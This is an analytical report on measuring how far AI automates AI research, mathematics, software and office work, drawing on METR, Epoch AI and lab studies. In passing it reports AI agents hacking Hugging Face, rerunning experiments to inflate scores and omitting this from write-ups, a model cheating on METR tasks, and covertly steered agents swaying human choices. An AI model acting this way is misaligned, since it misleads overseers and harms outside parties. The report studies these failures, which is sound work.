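A team that writes 1,000 lines of code a week by hand might start using agents that produce another 9,000, mostly scripts for plots and extra tests that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI would then write 90% of the team's code, but it would have replaced none of their work, because people would still write the same 1,000 lines. The extra tests may catch some bugs, but the team wouldn't be ten times as productive.

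The example exaggerates, because real teams also use AI for the code they used to write themselves. But it still explains the guess in a 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog that AI could write 90% of a company's code while making its engineers less than twice as productive. A commenter there objected to "fraction of work done by AIs" for a related reason, that AI changes what work a company does.

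Agent-hours have the same weakness, and a single project can distort them. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If all of them ran the whole time, that comes to 110,000 eight-hour workdays, or about 440 years for one person working 250 days a year. The result was a great achievement in mathematics, but it added little to AI research.

Neither measure shows how much each hour of work contributes to a better model. By the speed-up formula, if AI did 90% of the hours instantly, research would go ten times as fast. At level 3, AI doesn't do its part instantly, because a person has to direct and check it, and experiments take time to run even when AI designs them. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for code and experiments.

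*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, listed what was missing from the evidence at the time:

- Most tests of AI covered software engineering, and few covered coming up with ideas or choosing between them.
- It was unclear how far good test results led to faster work in a real company.
- There was little data on the effects of automation, for example whether safety teams gained as much from AI as other teams, or how often AI's mistakes got past human reviewers.

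Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures to fill these gaps, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its spending between people and machines, and how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions. They advised reading the measures together because each can mislead alone. For instance, more AI involvement in important decisions would be much more worrying if defects in AI's work were also rising.

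OpenAI has since done part of this. It published the staff survey and estimates how many workweeks go into each area of research. Work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any area. But OpenAI links the rise to new hires, transfers from other teams, and an incident in July when its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The figure therefore doesn't show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research.

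The question about missed mistakes is also open. Pistillo and colleagues point out that outsiders have tested companies' automatic monitors by planting harmful actions for them to find, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

### METR's trial of programmers, and what followed

People's impressions of how much AI helps them can be wrong, and the best-known evidence is a 2025 randomized trial by METR. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers did real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterward still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

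In a follow-up, METR (2025) gave AI agents 18 tasks from two of the same projects. The tasks had taken the human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR graded the results with automatic tests and by hand. It found that agents often wrote code that worked but needed more effort before a project could accept it, for example because documentation was missing. Success rates based on automatic tests can therefore overstate how much useful work an agent does.

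The trial is now out of date, because it tested early-2025 models in large, mature projects. Newer data from METR (2026) suggested a speed-up instead. By then, many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison harder.

The finding about self-assessment has held up better. In May 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI (METR, 2026). METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and because earlier studies had shown that people judge their own speed-up badly. The same doubt applies to the OpenAI researchers' claim that they would trade 40% of their colleagues for agents.

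METR then tried to measure progress directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied Anthropic's data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

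The score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR says this drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9 times. AI therefore made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That is a large effect, but far less than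 the tenfold gain that AI's 90% share of the code might suggest. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

The exact number is uncertain. METR had no control group, and benchmarks measure well-specified tasks, on which AI may improve faster than on the messy work that customers need. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, so outsiders can't check the judgement about the 80%. Still, METR had far more access than any previous outsider, and it took no payment from Anthropic.

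The redactions also affect how to read Anthropic's own reports. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

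### An early rise under human direction

By late 2026, AI played a large part in more than 90% of AI research work at Anthropic and led about a quarter of it, but did none of it alone. This is evidence that AI will do a large share of research tasks early, but not that full automation will come early, since people still choose the goals and approve the results.

If Anthropic's share at level 4 kept growing by 25 points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028, close to OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. This straight-line forecast is crude. Growth could slow because the tasks AI leads first are probably the easiest for it, or speed up because each new model can take over several kinds of task at once.

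People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the summer of 2026, for example, the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models after the Hugging Face incident. People at Anthropic also still make the consequential decisions. Pistillo and colleagues consider decision-making the part of research that companies have handed over least to AI.

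A person may sign off on a decision that an AI effectively made, though. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents advised people on choices after researchers had secretly told each agent which option to favor. People chose that option 86% of the time. If research managers rely on agents' recommendations as heavily, AI could be choosing the direction of some research that the company still rates at level 4.

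## Tests of AI on complete research projects

When a researcher and an agent work together, it can be hard to tell who did the research. A cleaner test is to give an agent a research problem in a closed environment, let it work alone for hours or days, and compare its result with what people achieved on the same problem. Several groups ran tests like this in 2026. Agents did best when they could check their score as often as they liked, and did worse the more they had to decide for themselves.

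### Improving a given score

Anthropic's speed test, in which Claude rewrites a small model's training code to make it run faster, leaves the agent very little to decide. According to Clark, the average speed-up was 2.9 times in May 2025, 16.5 times in November, 30 times in February 2026 and 52 times in April. In eleven months, Claude went from a smaller speed-up than a skilled person achieves in a working day to one 13 times as large as that person's. The starting code must have been very inefficient to allow such large gains. Engineers have already tuned the code for a frontier company's core training run, so an agent is unlikely to make that code 52 times faster.

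Clark also tracks two older tests that resemble a researcher's routine work. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code that accompanies a published paper, makes it run, and reads off the results. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 past machine-learning competitions and is scored on the share in which it would have won a medal.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (hardest tasks) | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
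| MLE-Bench | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |

In PostTrainBench, a harder test, an agent receives a small open model that has only been pretrained and has to train it further to do well on a given benchmark. The score is an average over four models and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, coding, health questions and other subjects. By April 2026 the best agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 25 to 28%. The human score of 51% comes from the finished versions of the same models that their developers released publicly.

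That comparison is unfair to both sides. The developers were skilled teams with far more time and computing power than an agent gets in a test, but their models had to be good at everything at once, while an agent could train a separate copy for each benchmark. The agents' scores are also probably out of date, because several generations of stronger models have come out since April.

### Inventing a training method

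In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents the safety research problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

Two of the company's researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. They worked a combined 800 hours, roughly seven times as many as two people working eight-hour days for a week, so their higher score came partly from doing more work. Clark adds that the experiment was small and that the result didn't carry over to a production model.

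Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran a larger experiment on ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. For each behavior, a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 went through the following steps:

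1. Four "librarian" agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five research agents each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also an AI, read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
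5. The agents posted their results where the whole team could read them, and started again. This went on for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model is honest in 40% of cases and training raises that to 70%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each behavior had three to five benchmarks, and the team combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. This stopped agents from scoring well by working on only the easiest benchmark.

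The best methods closed anywhere from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task). They also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

To compare the agents with humans, 28 safety researchers were each given up to eight hours to propose a method. All had at least a year's experience and had published on one of the behaviors. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports a 20% margin on deception.

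The human baseline was weak, however. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them, while an agent team tried about 150 methods per behavior. For three of the seven behaviors, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Picking the best of 150 methods also overstates the agents' performance, because some methods score high by chance. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues concede most of this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

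They also tested whether agents need a person to choose their direction. Thirty runs started from one of the human ideas and thirty left the choice to the agents, and both groups did about equally well. This is some evidence against the view that people will continue to choose research directions, but the choice was narrow. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published approach, and on power seeking, 95% belonged to a single family. The agents were choosing among known treatments for well-studied problems, and people had already decided which problems mattered and how to measure success.

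The side effects deserve more attention than they got. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores on all ten behaviors, and by at least 9.5 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if drops and gains were equally likely, all ten would be drops only about once in a thousand times. A company would hesitate to ship a model that lies less but follows instructions worse, and the test did not reward the agents for avoiding losses too small to disqualify their methods.

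A last experiment came closer to an AI improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received all of Anthropic's training. The audit covered only the ten behaviors that the agents were trying to fix.

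### Matching a paper the agent hasn't read

Published methods could improve all ten behaviors. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests what happens when known methods aren't enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, published in October 2026.

Epoch AI chose a recent paper that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen. The paper introduced SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO is used in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model skills such as reasoning and following instructions. Epoch AI gave each model a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of computing on an AI chip, and asked it to find a better method without internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

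Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement over the existing method the agent could match. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 51.5 would have matched 15% of the improvement. Epoch AI also ran versions of the test in which the model knew the paper.

| Model | Did it know the paper? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading |
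| Claude Fable 5 | No | No real improvement |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes, it received the text | Short of SDPO |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, probably from its training data | The highest score, but short of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes, probably from its training data | Tried SDPO, then gave it up after several bad experiments |

The generous figure for Sol does not account for how much its method slowed training. With equal training time and without the part that broke the task's rules, the gain fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

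Both models also exaggerated what they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best result, which makes a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both write-ups described the new methods at length without making clear that they did little or already existed.

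Chen and colleagues also found their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, 26 of which were reruns to get a higher score by chance. The cheating did little damage because a rule limited what counted as a new method and a second monitor searched the records afterward. In InnovationEval, people had to find the inflated results by reading the submissions.

A test based on one paper is limited evidence, though. Published techniques are the successes among many projects, most of which went nowhere. An agent that made a comparable discovery in one project out of ten would be extremely useful to a frontier company but would still fail this test nine times out of ten. Nobody gave human researchers the same 3,000 hours and starting code, so their success rate is unknown. The test also goes out of date quickly, because new models are trained on data that includes the paper. Owen and Bye plan to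 repeat it with other papers.

These objections don't explain why the models that knew the answer failed. A good researcher who has the SDPO paper should be able to reproduce it, and a lack of original ideas can't explain Fable 5's failure when it had the text. Agents apparently still find it difficult to run a delicate training experiment and work out why it failed, which fits what Owen's interviewees said in 2024 about analyzing results.

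### Choosing the question

The agents in InnovationEval were given a number to raise, whereas The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, had to produce a whole paper, including the idea. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites this as an early proof of concept.

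Sakana AI's result is modest. Its staff picked three papers from a larger set and submitted them to the workshop, where one passed review. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so passing was much easier than getting into the main conference, and about two of three ordinary submissions would have passed on average. Still, the system completed every step from idea to manuscript, and it ran on models that are now well over a year old.

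In November 2026, METR updated its main set of tests and added tasks that depend on judgement, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, which is the job of METR's own researchers, and those researchers grade the design. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

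METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with a count of zero useful designs. Perhaps a design can be competent enough to pass and still test nothing that METR wants to know. Many papers by human beginners are likewise competent but don't answer a useful question.

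### The length of task AI can finish

METR is best known for a measure called the time horizon. Its staff pay skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long each one takes. Then AI agents try the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, which can be written as

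chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and *k* describes how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the agent works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent with an eight-hour horizon usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

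In Clark's list, the horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, it had reached about a work week for GPT-6 Astra by November and was doubling every 3.6 months.

A 50% chance of success is a low standard for work that nobody checks. Suppose the 50% horizon, *h*, is 40 hours. If *k*, the steepness of the fitted curve, is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks. If *k* is 0.6, it does so only on 4-hour tasks. Small changes in the curve therefore matter a lot, and METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its curve could lower recent models' 50% horizon by up to 35% and double their 80% horizon.

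An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks about as long as its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So running the agent again would help with only some of its failures.

The measure is less reliable for long tasks. In the older set, only 5 of 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR could therefore say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours. It couldn't give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long they would take people.

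### Extending the trend to mid-2028

The November figures roughly match Chan and colleagues' tentative date of mid-2028 for months-long AI research projects. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 1,550 hours, or nine months of full-time work, by June 2028. If each doubling took twice as long, it would reach about 250 hours, or six weeks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the starting point is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the forecast by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks look shorter than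 they are, and the trend could also be wrong.

Doublings of AI's time horizon may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress in 2023 and 2024 came from moving through this easier range. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, which is reassuring for the forecast within the range of task lengths tested. Nobody has measured the relationship at 1,500 hours.

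The largest doubt is whether METR's tasks represent real work, which is messier. The tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, and the people who set the human times were new to each project. Someone who has worked on a code base for three years would finish a task rated at eight hours much faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projected horizons at 80% success with the companies' own data. He finds that the projected horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks that agents complete at that success rate inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google.

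If that gap stayed at 33 times, AI would be able to do messy tasks of any given length about 18 months after clean ones, which would move the mid-2028 date to around the end of 2029. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. This is a serious objection to the date, but with a delay of a year or two, AI could still do months-long projects around 2030, well before Erdil's date for remote work as a whole.

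### Whether judgement is catching up

InnovationEval had a score and the agents still did badly, so it doesn't quite fit the simple reading of these tests, that agents are strong wherever a score exists and weak wherever they have to choose what to pursue. The agents didn't lack computing power. Each model had about 40 times the roughly 75 chip-hours that a team in the study by Chen and colleagues needed to train 150 methods.

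The difference in starting points is probably the better explanation. Published methods can greatly improve small models with obvious flaws, and an agent can find the best method by trying many of them. InnovationEval started from a strong method that already included the easy improvements. A frontier company's training recipe does too, so InnovationEval is the better guide to research at the frontier, even though it is only one paper.

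OpenRSI, an early-stage academic project, plans larger tests, with runs that use up to about 20,000 chip-hours each and start from influential human recipes for training models. The project sets its checks in advance. The runs will test whether agents can handle experiments that need a lot of compute, which smaller tests can't show.

AI's judgement seems to be improving. METR's rating for designing evaluations rose within a year, and Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. Picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with either, but a model that picks well can be combined with an agent that produces hundreds of candidates.

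AI's improvement on research tasks that are hard to verify doesn't by itself mean that the gap with checkable tasks is closing, because AI is also improving very fast on those. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, and warned that tasks whose answers are hard to verify may not have seen the same acceleration. There is good reason to expect the two kinds of task to progress at different speeds, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. AI's ability to design evaluations has two ratings, a year apart, which is too few to tell whether going from "borderline" to consistently useful will take six months or five years.

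## How other kinds of work compare

AI research counts as early only if AI is taking over other work more slowly. In 2026, AI was automating most office work more slowly than AI research, but it was automating mathematics faster.

### Mathematics

The Navier–Stokes solution was one of several famous AI proofs that year. In October OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no fast program is likely to beat the standard approximate methods even slightly. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

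People still had a part in this work. The clearest example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a gap, and Wiles needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to close it. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete version of the proof that a computer can check. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

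A checkable proof is written in a formal language, and a small program accepts each step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. An agent that makes a mistake finds out at once, without taking up a reviewer's time. Dozens of agents can therefore work on separate parts and rely on each other's results. Wiles and Taylor had already supplied the argument, and the researcher directed the team. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches Fermat's theorem, but that statement is short.

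*Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that two months later Claude Fable 5.2 did the same work in 30 hours, about a ninth of the original time. A finished version already existed by then, so the newer model may not account for all of the speedup.

How much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes result is disputed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the direction and agents did the work, much as in AI research today.

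AI scores on standard mathematics tests are close to the maximum. The newsletter Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. This does not automate a mathematician's whole job, which also includes deciding which questions are worth asking and teaching students.

### Software engineering

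Programs are harder to check than proofs, because a test covers only what its writer thought of. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, so an agent can't have seen the solutions online. The tasks include getting billing right, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best of eight combinations of model and tools, Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, or about 31 of 80. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so each one accounts for 10 percentage points of the score.

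That figure is hard to reconcile with the view of Latent Space, whose writers used GPT-6 Astra on their own practical tasks and described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". However, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on the paper's benchmark but calls it bad at software engineering. Part of the explanation may be whose project the agent is working on. Someone starting a new program can accept whatever conventions the agent picks, but a company with a ten-year-old billing system has its own rules, many of them unwritten. A change that breaks one of those rules is a failure even if the code runs.

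### Office work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which includes research, design and data tools. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, with one try per task and no human help. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Staff then graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague.

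Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), every piece of this work would still have needed revision or been thrown out. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

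In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that six models, including two newer ones, still did not meet the employee standard on any of the tasks. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main finding. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a serious weakness if a company hopes to have agents check other agents' work.

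Claude's score rose quickly, from 65% to 82% between two versions a few weeks apart. The test also understates progress a little, because the staff remove tasks that models have mastered. They dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If the test had kept that task and the October leaders had received full marks on it, they would have averaged about 68%.

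The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid computer work. Its 240 projects were commissioned by clients from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An AI succeeds on a project only if human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 did best, succeeding on 38 projects (15.8%). When the index came out less than a year earlier, the best agent succeeded on 6 (2.5%). Stronger models have come out since July, so the rate is probably higher now.

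One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked far better than earlier attempts, but its crudely rounded prongs were below professional quality. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its 3D model, which was crude and untextured. An automatic judge that didn't open the 3D file would have missed this. An automatic judge built by the Center for AI Safety and its partner Scale Labs passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%.

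Models do much better on OpenAI's GDPval, where they matched industry experts soon after its release. GDPval emphasizes documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well, whereas many freelance projects require an agent to operate design software and look closely at the result. Agents are improving at operating software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, in about 40 minutes each. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% in about 75 minutes each.

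In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the result "almost" artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because simple errors no longer account for them.

### Medical diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians had to ask questions and order tests before diagnosing simulated cases, as in a clinic. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

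AI's lead over people is larger here than in office work, but the comparison somewhat overstates it. A generalist who met such a rare case in practice would refer the patient to a specialist. The journal also tends to publish cases that ended in a clear diagnosis, while many real patients get better, or leave, before anyone learns what was wrong. A simulated patient answers every question and never needs an examination, so the result covers one part of a doctor's job.

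### Physical work

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. OpenAI had not built it specially for robots, so the result is some evidence of how far general ability carries over to movement. But a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damage, and real floors and objects are less predictable.

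In a proof of concept on a narrow task, Google DeepMind's models ran a humanoid robot on real Mercedes-Benz production lines, where it picked and packed car parts with 96% success (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). At 1,000 parts a day, that rate would leave 40 failures for somebody to sort out. A factory can arrange the work to suit the robot, which an electrician's customer can't do.

### The results side by side

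The last row gives AI research for comparison.

| Work | Best result | Speed and reliability of feedback | Physical part | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Navier–Stokes solved; Fermat's theorem put in checkable form | Fast and almost certain for a formal proof | None | Navier–Stokes was an open prize problem |
| Software on private company code | 38.8% of attempts resolved | Fast, but tests miss unwritten rules | None | The companies' own engineers |
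| Epoch AI's staff work | 82% of requirements met, no task accepted | Slow, and relies on a colleague's judgement | None | 100%, the standard for an employee |
| Freelance projects | 15.8% accepted | Slow, and relies on the client's judgement | None | The paid professional's version |
| Medical diagnosis | 83% of very hard cases | Slow and often missing in a clinic, but known for published cases | Examination and treatment | Generalist physicians, 36% |
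| Packing car parts | 96% success | Seconds, reliable | All of it | Line workers, presumably close to 100% |
| Simulated humanoid | 61 of 100 episodes | Seconds, reliable | All of it, in simulation | People, presumably close to 100% |
| AI research | 15% of the gain from a method the model hadn't seen | Minutes for speed tests, months for a core training run | None, if chip factories are left out | The published method, 100% |

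The percentages can't be ranked, because 100% means something different in each row. Epoch AI reports the share of requirements met, while the Remote Labor Index reports the share of whole projects accepted. If a project had ten requirements and an agent had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten 14% of the time, which is about the acceptance rate on the freelance projects. Real failures cluster in the same projects, so the match is partly luck, but scores of 82% on one test and 15.8% on the other could describe equally good work.

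The human baselines differ just as much. MAI-DxO's 83% is impressive because generalists got 36%, while a robot's 96% is mediocre because people rarely drop a part. Test makers also choose tasks that suit their way of grading. Dawn Song, a computer scientist quoted in *AI #172*, presented Agents' Last Exam in June 2026 as a test of real projects from 55 desk occupations, graded objectively without human judges. Projects whose quality depends on taste would be hard to include, so a good score wouldn't show that AI can do the hardest part of many jobs.

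Spending per task also varies. In Song's figures, Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 performed about equally well, but Fable 5 cost roughly $15.70 a task and Composer 2.5 roughly $1.33. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 to $150 and up to 24 hours for each project. All of these budgets are far smaller than 10,000 agents working for 88 hours on one theorem. Agents might do better with that much effort on one bathroom redesign, but someone would still need to choose among the thousands of versions they produced.

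A single benchmark that applied one method across fields would solve part of this problem. GDPx, Kan and colleagues' benchmark, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design, software engineering and "recursive self-improvement", its term for AI research. They chose fields where the best models are worth their high price and left out government and real estate, whereas GDPval covers jobs chosen by their share of the economy. GDPx can therefore show how AI research compares with other well-paid work, but not whether AI will replace estate agents before AI researchers.

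### Whether easy checking or narrow work comes first

AI began automating mathematics early. This could be because proofs are the easiest work to check, or because proving theorems requires hardly any of the other abilities that Erdil and Barnett think hold up research, such as coordinating with colleagues. Erdil's reading of Moravec's paradox also implies that abstract reasoning would be automated early. So mathematics alone can't show whether verifiable feedback matters more than the range of abilities the work requires.

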